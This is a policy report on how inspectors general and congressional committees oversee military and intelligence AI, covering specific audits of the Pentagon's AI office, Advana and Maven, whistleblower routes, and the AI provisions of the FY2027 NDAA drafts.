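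Inspectors general have less leverage over their own agencies, which they cannot subpoena. If officials unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the agency, which helps little if the head is behind the refusal.

Ordinarily, an agency head may not block an inspector general's audit or investigation. Congress made an exception for national security. Under section 408, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* of the Department of Defense, the secretary has "authority, direction, and control" over any inquiry that requires access to information about:

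- sensitive operational plans;
- intelligence matters;
- counterintelligence matters;
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are conducting;
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

The secretary can stop the inspector general from starting or finishing such an inquiry, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena. The U.S. Code gives comparable powers to the director of national intelligence, in *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, and to the CIA director, in its section on that agency's inspector general.

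| Who can stop an inquiry | Which inquiries | On what ground | What Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of defense | Those that need information in the five categories | To preserve national security interests | The inspector general notifies committees within 30 days, and the secretary sends reasons within 30 days after that |
| Director of national intelligence | Any by the Intelligence Community's inspector general | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends reasons to the intelligence committees within 7 days |
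| CIA director | Any by the CIA's inspector general | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends reasons to the intelligence committees within 7 days |

The secretary's five categories cover almost all AI that is exempt from the civilian rules, so the secretary could stop an inquiry into nearly any of these systems. For example, a model that reads intercepted messages involves intelligence matters, and one that helps plan strikes involves operational plans.

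A secretary might reasonably use this power to delay an audit until an operation is over, because an audit spreads knowledge of the operation to more people. The notices make it hard to stop an inquiry without Congress finding out. But the committees may wait up to 60 days for the defense secretary's reasons, and the law does not require anyone to publish them.

Officials can also frustrate an inquiry without a formal order, by delaying or by withholding documents. The intelligence laws partly address this by requiring the inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence Community to certify twice a year whether they have had full and direct access to the information they need. If they exhaust the alternatives and still cannot get significant documents, they must notify the intelligence committees immediately. Officials may not refuse the Intelligence Community's inspector general a document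 solely because of its classification level or because it belongs to a restricted compartment.

Inspectors general have better access than most outside auditors. However, the Act does not permit them to publish information that another law keeps secret, so an office could examine an AI system thoroughly and leave almost no public record.

### How a classified complaint reaches Congress

Auditors visit a program occasionally, while its operators see how a model behaves every day. Suppose that an NSA analyst notices that a translation model keeps inserting threats that the speakers never made, and that supervisors go on using it. Section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives the analyst a route to Congress:

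1. The analyst reports the problem in writing to the inspector general of the Department of Defense or the Intelligence Community. The NSA's own inspector general can accept the complaint on behalf of the defense inspector general, and has seven days to pass it on.
2. The analyst confirms an intention to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
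3. The inspector general sends the complaint and that decision to the head of the agency, in this case the director of the NSA.
4. The director has seven days to forward everything to the intelligence committees, and may add comments.

The complaint should reach the committees about three weeks after the analyst's confirmation. If the director has a conflict of interest, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense instead.

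If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the analyst may contact the committees directly. But the analyst must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, and follow the agency head's directions on how to contact the committees securely. No court can review the decisions of the inspector general or the agency head in this process.

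The complaint must also concern something the law counts as urgent, such as a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress or a reprisal against a whistleblower. Differences of opinion about policy, such as a general objection to machine translation, do not qualify. A complaint about a model that reports threats that do not exist could well qualify. A complaint that a model seems unreliable would be harder to judge if nobody had measured its errors, because the analyst could offer only a handful of examples.

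In December 2024, Congress extended this route to former employees and former contractors, which matters for AI because many of the people who know how a model fails work for the supplier. The route also protects people who give an inspector general classified information they had no clearance to see, as long as they follow the security procedures.

The route covers intelligence activities, which leaves a gap on the military side. A soldier who sees an attack drone misidentify farm trucks as rocket launchers can complain to the defense inspector general, and the Act forbids reprisals. But the timetable for sending an analyst's complaint to Congress would probably not apply.

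Defense Secretary Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that he would overhaul the department's complaint system and end anonymous complaints. The Inspector General Act still forbids inspectors general from revealing an employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation. That protection does not help people who will come forward only if they can hide their identity from the inspector general too.

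### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Department of Defense. According to the Pennsylvania news site TribLive, each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general.

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of removal. Presidents already had to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but in his first term Trump dismissed inspectors general giving no reason beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring detailed, case-specific reasons, according to the legal news site Law & Crime. In January 2025, Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons.

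Storch and seven other fired inspectors general sued in February 2025. In September, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law by firing them. "That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted by the journalist Mike Spector. But she declined to reinstate them, reasoning that losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

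That reasoning leaves the safeguard weak. The notice period gives Congress time to object before a dismissal takes effect, but a president who skips it can still remove the inspector general the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* page lists the case as ongoing, so the courts may still provide another remedy.

Congress has done more to control who fills a vacancy. If the CIA's or the Intelligence Community's inspector general leaves, the deputy takes over temporarily. The president can choose someone else, but only from the staff of an inspector general's office, and must give the intelligence committees 30 days' notice with reasons. A president therefore cannot choose a political aide from outside those offices to serve until the Senate confirms a successor.

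The defense inspector general's office kept working on AI after the dismissals. Randolph Stone, who signed the office's main public report on AI policy in November 2024, also signed the memo that opened a follow-up in June 2026. Between those dates, the office published a highly critical audit of a data platform. Outsiders cannot know whether the career staff avoided any subjects for fear of what might happen to their leaders.

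### An evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office

By March 2024 the defense inspector general was examining the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Defense Department had created in 2022 by merging four offices and had put in charge of policy and strategy for data and AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024), the inspector general's office started the inquiry on its own initiative. It planned to assess how the AI office bought AI, made policy for it and promoted its use.

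The DoD Office of Inspector General (OIG), which has also called itself DoW OIG since September 2025, published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* in 2024. The full title also mentions acquisition, but the evaluation covers only strategy and policy because the evaluators found so much basic policy unfinished. They said they would consider a later evaluation of the AI that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys and builds.

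The evaluators read memos, strategies, draft policies and meeting records, and interviewed officials from four offices, including the chief information officer's staff and the department's office for privacy and civil liberties. This was a reasonable way to find out whether policies existed, but they did not test any AI systems, so they could not tell whether the systems worked.

The AI office was supposed to have a founding directive, setting out its responsibilities and authority, by June 1, 2022. Two years later, the directive was still a draft, as were a companion instruction on AI activities and the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. Officials blamed a staff shortage and the amount of coordination that a department-wide policy requires.

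The delay had practical effects. The evaluators found more than 60 official documents that still listed one of the four defunct offices as their owner, and the drafts would incorporate or cancel only six. The AI office and the chief information officer also disagreed about who was responsible for "digital infrastructure", because they understood "infrastructure" differently.

The evaluators concluded that the department might not be getting "the full benefits of AI". They did not examine whether the confusion made any system less safe, but it could, because a unit that finds a faulty model needs to know who has the authority to order a fix.

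The evaluators recommended that the AI office finish and publish the implementation plan, sort through the old documents, and then issue the directive and the instruction. The office neither agreed nor disagreed. It argued that it was already following implementation guidance, and asked the evaluators to attribute uneven progress to the department's "siloed structure". The evaluators declined because they had no evidence for that explanation.

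The office then supplied its completed plan, so the evaluators closed the first recommendation. The department later also issued the founding directive, according to Federal News Network. But in June 2026 the inspector general still listed the report as having open recommendations, most likely because the instruction was still missing.

In a DoD OIG press release, Storch called the evaluation "an important first step" in assessing the department's work on AI. The evaluation sped up the paperwork, since officials finished the plan and took over two older data policies while it was under way. When Trump dismissed Storch ten weeks later, the OIG had yet to report on the more revealing half of the original inquiry, which concerned the AI that the office was buying and building.

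### Unchecked data in Advana

DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) is relevant mainly because an AI system can fail when its data is wrong, even if the model is sound. The repository, known as Advana, gathers data from 437 systems across the department and other federal organizations, and held about 65.7 petabytes in May 2025. Officials told the auditors that it gives military and civilian decision makers AI capabilities for analyzing the data.

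The auditors examined the connections between Advana and the 387 systems that do not handle financial data. They tested 20 security controls from a federal standard. For controls that varied by system, they studied three systems closely. The public version of the audit blacks out the descriptions of all three.

They found that the AI office, which runs Advana:

- had connected 78 of the 387 systems without first making the required data-sharing agreements;
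- had given 26 of 29 privileged users, who have more extensive access than ordinary users, their rights on the basis of incomplete or inaccurate forms;
- had no effective process for monitoring who used the repository;
- did not check whether the data that arrived was accurate and complete;
- did not automatically tell the owners of the source systems when a transfer went wrong.

One of the three systems the auditors studied had been sending data since November 2021, but its owner and the AI office did not sign an agreement until October 2024, during the audit.

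The missing checks on incoming data are the most worrying finding for AI. If a depot's system stopped sending half its records, a model that forecasts ammunition shortages could mistake the missing records for missing ammunition. The auditors said bad data could affect, for example, decisions about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks. They did not show that it had caused a bad decision, and staff could name only limited cases in which senior leaders routinely used the nonfinancial data.

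Officials said they had not thought the federal standard applied to all the source systems, and also cited staff shortages and high turnover. The deputy under secretary for research and engineering, replying for the AI office, agreed to 2 of the 12 recommendations. The auditors classed the other 10 as unresolved.

The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the office planned to cut the number of systems with data-sharing agreements over two years and keep agreements only for unusual cases. This does not replace a check that would warn someone when a system starts sending incomplete data, though it may be a sensible way to reduce paperwork. The department also plans to split Advana and create a separate platform for warfighting and intelligence data, where the same weaknesses could do more harm.

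The audit shows that an inspector general has limited power after making a finding. An agency must decide how to respond to an audit's recommendations within six months, in this case by early November 2026. If it agrees with them but does not finish the work within a year of the report, the inspector general must keep listing the matter in the office's twice-yearly reports to Congress. Beyond that, the office depends on embarrassment and the committees' interest to get the agency to act.

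### What is public about the classified evaluations

Three of the Defense Department inspector general's AI evaluations are classified. The office published only the title of the earliest, *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019). The second, from August 2023, examined how the defense intelligence agencies use human language technology, software for tasks such as transcribing and translating speech. The latest is a joint evaluation with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's inspector general of how that agency integrated Maven.

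Maven began in 2017 as a project to help analysts process drone video. Its software finds, labels and tracks objects and people in images from aircraft and satellites. The NGA took over the imagery work in December 2022, and the AI office took over the rest.

The two inspectors general announced their evaluation in September 2024 in DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2024). They planned to assess how effectively the agency had brought Maven into its own operations and supplied it to the rest of the department. They issued the report on February 10, 2026, shortly before US forces used Maven in the Iran war.

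The department's inspector general revealed very little about the result. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows one open recommendation and marks its text as classified. But NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) briefly summarizes the evaluation and includes what appears to be the same recommendation.

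The mostly favorable summary credits the agency with significant progress and with supplying Maven in line with department policy. It mentions one shortcoming, which the evaluators called "outside the scope of this effort". The agency had no formal process for deciding which of Maven's AI capabilities to develop first, or for standardizing and maintaining them. The evaluators recommended that it create one, with milestones and a way for users to submit requests.

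This is useful management advice, but Congress and the public cannot learn from it how often Maven mistakes one object for another. The classified text may contain such figures, but the stated objective gives little reason to expect them, since an agency can integrate a tool efficiently without knowing its error rate. The objective also focused on the NGA, so the part of Maven that moved to the AI office may have received little attention.

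The evaluation took 17 months, which is not unusual for a classified inquiry involving two offices. But developers can retrain or replace an AI model several times in that period, so evaluators can easily end up describing a system that operators no longer use.

AI was also a small part of the NGA inspector general's work. The office made 39 new recommendations in the six months covered by the summary. At least 29 came from an accounting firm's audit of the agency's financial statements, and one concerned Maven.

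The public can learn even less about the CIA. The law requires its inspector general's twice-yearly reports to be classified. They go to the director, who has 30 days to send them to the intelligence committees, and they must list every inquiry by title or subject. The committees would therefore learn of an inquiry into a CIA AI model, but the public might never hear of the inquiry. The law gives the Intelligence Community's inspector general more freedom to release an unclassified version.

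### The follow-up of June 2026

On June 29, 2026, the defense inspector general began checking what had happened to earlier recommendations. The memo, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), names five reports. Three deal mainly with AI: the 2024 evaluation of the AI office and the classified reports on language technology and the NGA's use of Maven. The other two are about quantum technologies.

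The follow-up is a good sign, because agencies can more easily ignore a recommendation when nobody checks on it. The language technology report was almost three years old by then and still had at least one open recommendation. The memo also reminds officials that the inspector general has a legal right of access to the people and materials the office considers necessary.

Its objective, however, is only to determine the status of open recommendations on AI policy and procedures. The evaluators could close the Maven recommendation once the NGA adopts a formal process, even if the software has not become more accurate. The Advana audit is not on the list, although the department had left ten of that audit's recommendations unresolved only weeks before. The memo allows the office to change the objective as the work proceeds and sets no completion date.

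### The findings that never appear

The table sorts the defense inspector general's five reports by the kind of problem that the public can see in them.

| Subject | Date | What is public | Problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | November 2019 | Title | Unknown |
| Language technology in defense intelligence agencies | August 2023 | Title | Unknown |
| The department's AI office | November 2024 | Report | Missing policy |
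| The NGA's integration of Maven | February 2026 | Title and a short summary | Missing procedure |
| Advana | May 2026 | Report with redactions | Weak data controls |

Inspectors general have not publicly reported any faulty model behavior, such as a model misidentifying too many vehicles or becoming less accurate after an update. Nor have they publicly reported officers approving a model's recommendations without checking them. Secrecy explains part of this, since an enemy could exploit a published list of the objects that a targeting model tends to miss. But the reviews behind the two public reports did not look for such faults, so there were none to redact.

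Reports by civilian inspectors general can be more informative. In 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs published a report on chatbots that clinical staff were using. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the department had provided two general-purpose chat tools without the safeguards it applied to a separate program for drafting clinical notes. It had no way to identify records that staff had created with AI, so it could not check them for errors that might have harmed patients.

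The inspector general also reported that the department's AI leaders had put fast access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical and had compared the chatbots to a search engine. The inspector general called that comparison flawed because a chatbot composes new text from its sources. The department accepted the recommendations, which included assessing the tools as high-impact AI and adding them to its existing patient-safety monitoring.

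Even these findings were mainly about oversight, and FedScoop's account includes no figure for how often the chatbots were wrong. But it does describe which tools were in use, what could go wrong and why officials had not prevented it. Maven's inspectors general have not made any of this information public about Maven.

The Department of Homeland Security is a closer comparison, because its secretary can also stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) describes a public report in which the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and listing its uses of AI, but identified 20 areas for improvement. An inspector general can therefore still publicly criticize how an agency manages AI, even if the agency's head has the power to block inquiries.

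Besides openness, the veterans' inspector general had the advantage of a rule to measure the department against. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, and the inspector general could show that the chatbots fell short of them. The defense inspector general could write a similar report about a chatbot in a military hospital, because the memorandum also covers the Department of Defense's ordinary systems. The memorandum sets no standard for a targeting aid, and Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't either.

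Inspectors general usually compare what an agency does with what it is supposed to do. Where no rule sets how accurate a model must be or how often it must be tested, the easiest problem to find is the missing rule. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered, due by September 2026, could fill this gap if it sets specific testing requirements. It would help even if it is secret, because an inspector general could still hold an agency to it and report the result to Congress in a classified annex.

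## What are the defense and intelligence committees told, and what can they compel?

An inspector general can recommend that the Pentagon fix an AI program, but Congress can cut off its funding. The defense and intelligence committees can also write binding rules, even before a system has hurt anyone. But they depend on the agencies that run exempt AI for most of what they know about it, and fewer members hear about a program as it becomes more secret.

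In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved legal rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, but in early December the rules were still part of a bill and not yet law.

### From a letter to a law

The committees' mildest tools are letters and briefings. Any member can write to the secretary of defense, but no general law requires an answer, and Senator Gallego's June letter on autonomous weapons has had no public reply. A committee chair's letter has more force because the chair helps write the department's next budget and policy law. Briefings are quick and can cover classified matters, but officials choose what to show.

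Congress can demand written reports from the department in a statute or in the committee report that accompanies a bill. A demand in a committee report isn't legally binding, but officials usually comply because they will need the committee's goodwill the following year. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments, contains several demands for reports. In one, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, asks for a report on the department's plan for a national-security AI institute under a law Congress passed the year before.

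At a hearing, members can question officials face to face, often in public. But each member usually has only a few minutes, and officials can offer to discuss anything classified behind closed doors. The committees also do much of their work in closed session. The Senate committee and six of its seven subcommittees drafted the 2026 defense bill that way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

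A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents. It works better against a company than against the government. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to do so when the president claims executive privilege. Suing to enforce a subpoena is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

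Conditions on money are often more effective, because the department has to comply before it can spend the money. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the department handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats and some overdue reports. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the next NDAA, has at least eight sections that limit funds until the department supplies a report, briefing, analysis or other information. One restricts the Air Force secretary's travel money until the committees get a briefing on a laboratory building project.

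None of those eight section titles mentions AI, though one concerns how the department buys software and another the industry that makes small drones. Judging by the titles, the committee was willing to restrict an official's travel over a laboratory but doesn't appear to have used the same pressure to get a targeting model's test results.

The committees' strongest tool is legislation. A provision in the NDAA is much more likely to become law than a separate bill, because Congress has passed the act every year for more than six decades. The president can veto the whole act, but that would also block military pay raises and construction projects. Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the act for fiscal year 2021.

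### How access narrows with secrecy

Federal law gives the committees a right to information about secret activities, but fewer people are entitled to it as the activity becomes more sensitive. The table lists the main rules, which come from sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the US Code for intelligence and section 119 of title 10 for special access programs.

| Activity | Who in Congress hears of it | When |
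|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity other than covert action | Both intelligence committees | Continuously, including significant activities still being planned |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Normally before it starts |
| Covert action in "extraordinary circumstances" | Eight congressional leaders | Normally before it starts |
| Special access program in the Department of Defense | The defense committees | At least 30 days before it starts, then yearly |
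| Special access program with a reporting waiver | The chair and senior minority member of each defense committee | On the same schedule |

Agencies' basic duty is to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", though they may take account of the need to protect sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. They do not need the committees' approval before starting an activity.

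In a covert action, the government tries to influence conditions abroad and does not intend to acknowledge its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding. To protect vital national interests, the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress: the four party leaders in the House and Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The other committee members receive only a general description. After 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or explain to the eight why it is still essential to limit access.

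These rules could matter for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 does not bind the CIA. If the agency used a drone that picked its own targets in a covert action, eight lawmakers might be the only people outside the executive branch who knew about the operation. They generally could not discuss it with colleagues or consult an engineer about the drone.

The laws require agencies to report activities, operations and programs, but not specifically the software these use. An agency could report a message-interception program as fully as it thinks the law requires without mentioning that a language model now decides which messages analysts read. A committee would learn this only if an official volunteered it or a member asked.

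### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national-security lawyer, makes the best-known argument about how AI affects this oversight in *The Double Black Box* (2025). She describes national-security decisions as one black box, because secrecy prevents the public and most of Congress from seeing how officials make them. An AI system is a second black box inside the first, because even the officials who use it may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer.

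The secrecy of national-security programs and the opacity of AI each make the other problem worse. The few lawmakers with access to an ordinary secret program can at least ask the responsible officials for their reasons, but an official who relied on a model may be able to say only that it gave a high score and had usually been right before. Outsiders can test ordinary opaque AI, such as software that screens loan applications, and can compare its decisions and sue. Secrecy rules out most of this for a military or intelligence system. Deeks worries that overseers will therefore find it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently and can justify what they do.

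Congress has long overseen machines its members do not understand. A senator can ask how often a jet engine fails without knowing how air flows through it. Committees could similarly ask how often a targeting model mistakes a civilian truck for a rocket launcher, how its testers measured this and how often operators reject its advice.

This objection is good, but it only addresses the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself. The committees still need someone to run the tests, keep the logs and hand over the results. An engine's failure is also easier to recognize than a wrong recommendation. If a model wrongly marks a house as a weapons store and a strike destroys it, the error may go unrecorded unless someone investigates the site. Deeks's argument is therefore strongest where nobody records or checks what the AI recommended.

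Her main proposal for Congress is a framework law for high-risk national-security AI, modeled partly on the rules for covert action. Congress would define the high-risk uses, require senior officials to approve them and have the agencies notify the committees. This would help with the gap in the present laws, because the use of AI would itself trigger the notice. But "high-risk" is hard to define. A covert action begins with a deliberate decision by the president, whereas AI can enter a program through a routine software update. Agencies will have little to report if the definition is too narrow, and the committees will receive more notices than they can read if it is too broad.

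### What the committees can do before harm occurs

The case for relying on Congress rests largely on one old example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a program to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of personal data. The program caused a public outcry, and Congress ended its funding in 2003, before the agency had built the full system.

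No inspector general could have done that, and a court can generally hear a case only from someone who has been harmed or is about to be. The committees can refuse to fund a program because they think it is a bad idea, and their members answer to voters for that choice. They can also attach conditions in a classified annex, which lets them act on secret programs.

But the same law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence and put the details in a classified annex. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the research had moved to an office at the NSA. This may have been a sensible compromise between privacy and counterterrorism, but it also left most voters, and probably many members of Congress, wrongly believing that the whole program had ended.

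Congress also knew about Total Information Awareness because the agency had described it openly. The committees can prevent harm from a system only if they know it exists.

### What the Senate committee approved in June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026, and approved it by 18 votes to 9. The Senate Armed Services Committee summary describes a section that would put the department's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law. Arms Control Today gives the fullest account of the rules:

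- **Human judgment.** Staff would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- **Supervision and shutdown.** People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. It would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to give its controllers adequate data.
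- **Records.** Systems would have to maintain records of the data and logic they used to select targets.
- **Testing.** The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- **Incidents.** A central repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The department could not use autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

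The duty to keep records may be the most useful of these for oversight. After a bad strike, investigators could compare what the system detected with what was there, and see whether it had followed its intended logic. With a modern neural network, the "logic" might be only a confidence score, but a log of scores, images and operators' responses would still let investigators find patterns across cases that they couldn't see in a single one.

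The incident repository would serve a similar purpose across the department. If an Army unit finds that a vehicle detector fails in dust storms, a Marine unit with the same detector might currently learn this by having the same failure. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before anyone dies, but they are easy to leave out, since units may not want to report their own mistakes. The committees would benefit only if they could see the entries.

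The nuclear provision grew out of a bipartisan 2023 effort by Senator Ed Markey and three House members. It bans AI from making the decision to launch but not from the work that leads up to it. According to Arms Control Today, the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. An AI system could therefore still recommend targets, and probably help judge whether an attack was under way. Someone with only minutes to decide whether to launch might depend heavily on that judgment.

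In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it was not trying to slow the military's use of them. Elsewhere in the bill, the committee orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, security standards for those agents, and an assessment of whether reliance on AI is eroding essential combat skills.

It also assigns the testing to an office that may be too small to do it. The administration's budget request would cut the testing director's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the rules and accepted the cut, the office would have a new legal duty and far less money to carry it out.

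### The bill behind the text

Most of the language comes from the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, introduced it on June 8. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted their language into its base text two days later, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

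The Coons-Reed bill contains neither the duty to record target selection nor the incident repository, so the committee must have added them. Kelly's influence is clearer in the shutdown rules. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require operators to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force. But it provides for human responsibility "when appropriate given system design", so a design that leaves little room for human control might become an excuse for not having it.

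The U.S. Senate text of the Coons-Reed bill would make the Pentagon's review permanent and change it considerably. The committee may have altered some details, but the comparison shows where the drafters started.

| | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Autonomous weapons, with exemptions | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", with exemptions |
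| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves | Three senior officials at each stage | The under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need | The under secretary can temporarily waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for a compelling national interest |

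The earlier start and the three-year limit are improvements, because an AI system and its surroundings can change greatly in three years. But an approval would also cover any "substantially similar variant", so a retrained model could be covered by the approval of the one it replaced. Requiring only one official to agree, instead of three, is a loss. The under secretary for research and engineering promotes new technology. The under secretary for policy is better placed to ask whether a weapon is wise to use, but would no longer have a formal vote.

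The bill might bring targeting software under a detailed rule. Its review applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops or fields, which seems to include a model that ranks buildings for an officer to strike. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and the department could argue that this exception covers the model. The bill doesn't define an artificial intelligence capability, so the text alone doesn't settle the question. Adding a sentence that names decision-support software would settle it.

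The bill also divides autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines them by risk. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose moderate to high risk. The bill does not state what an operator must know, check or approve at either level.

AI that is not a weapon reaches the higher level if it uses certain personal data or if its failure would severely damage the department's ability to carry out the mission. Harm to civilians is not part of that test. A targeting aid that wrongly identified a few homes as targets, among thousands of correct ones, might not reach the higher level because the mission would still succeed.

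Under one exception in the bill, the secretary could use a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, and the exception would apply only if none of them objected within 30 days. This is the closest the bill comes to Deeks's model, and it goes further because a single committee could block the exception.

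That power might not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot block an executive action by a vote, because Congress must pass a law and present it to the president. A committee veto also bypasses that process. Agencies have still obeyed many committee vetoes since 1983, because the committees also control their funding. The clause could work in practice if the secretary wanted to stay on good terms with the committees.

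The bans on surveillance and lethal force are narrower than they appear. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's text as banning the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Coons-Reed version bans doing this without a warrant but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Like the similar promise in NSPM-11, this ban mostly forbids what is already illegal. The ban on lethal force applies to autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same unclear phrase on which the rest of the bill depends.

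### The House text and the rival bills

The House Armed Services Committee's draft, *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT*, from the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, has sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying AI models rapidly and updating the Pentagon's autonomy policy. It seems to leave the main rules for autonomous weapons in a policy that the Pentagon can revise, while the Senate committee would write them into law.

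The House and Senate drafts are closest on incident reporting. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, by Jacqueline Brown of the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the House proposal as a first-of-its-kind program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would go further than a repository by covering vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that may not have caused an incident yet. Because both drafts contain similar ideas, some form of incident reporting is more likely to become law than the Senate's other AI rules.

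The difference fits a wider pattern that Field (2026) described in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, with the House more favorable to industry and the Senate more inclined to require reports from officials and limit their travel. She also saw both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

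Other members wanted stricter or more specific rules:

- Gillibrand's bill covers the companies as well as the department. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) defines a "covered contractor" as one that develops or provides a frontier AI model for the department, and its list of "covered incidents" starts with theft.
- Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety rules for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. It counts the Senate intelligence committee among the committees it concerns.
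- Representative Don Beyer's bill came in July, after the committees had finished their drafts. The U.S. House's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" over autonomous weapons and other AI-enabled systems.

Senator Elissa Slotkin had her own proposal. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

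*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the outside group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked both committees to ensure that members of the armed forces have final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It cited Vice President JD Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. The Senate text does not clearly go that far, because it keeps the directive's flexible standard of "appropriate" judgment.

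### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, after an earlier attempt to bring it to the floor failed. The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which gave senators another reason to object.

The Senate had not begun debate by then. On July 14 a motion to move toward considering the bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that Democrats blocked it to protest the administration's handling of the Iran war. The delay also held up the bill's rules on military AI, which two senior Democrats had written.

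The bills had barely advanced by October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the bill that the full House had passed with the one that only the Senate committee had approved. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the Senate's defense spending bill, also refers to the authorization act by the number of that committee-approved bill. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on November 23 that Congress still had to agree on appropriations for the fiscal year that had begun on October 1.

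In early December there was no public sign that the Senate had passed the bill or that the two chambers had agreed on a final text. This is late but not extraordinary. Since fiscal year 1977, defense authorization acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, or in mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service.

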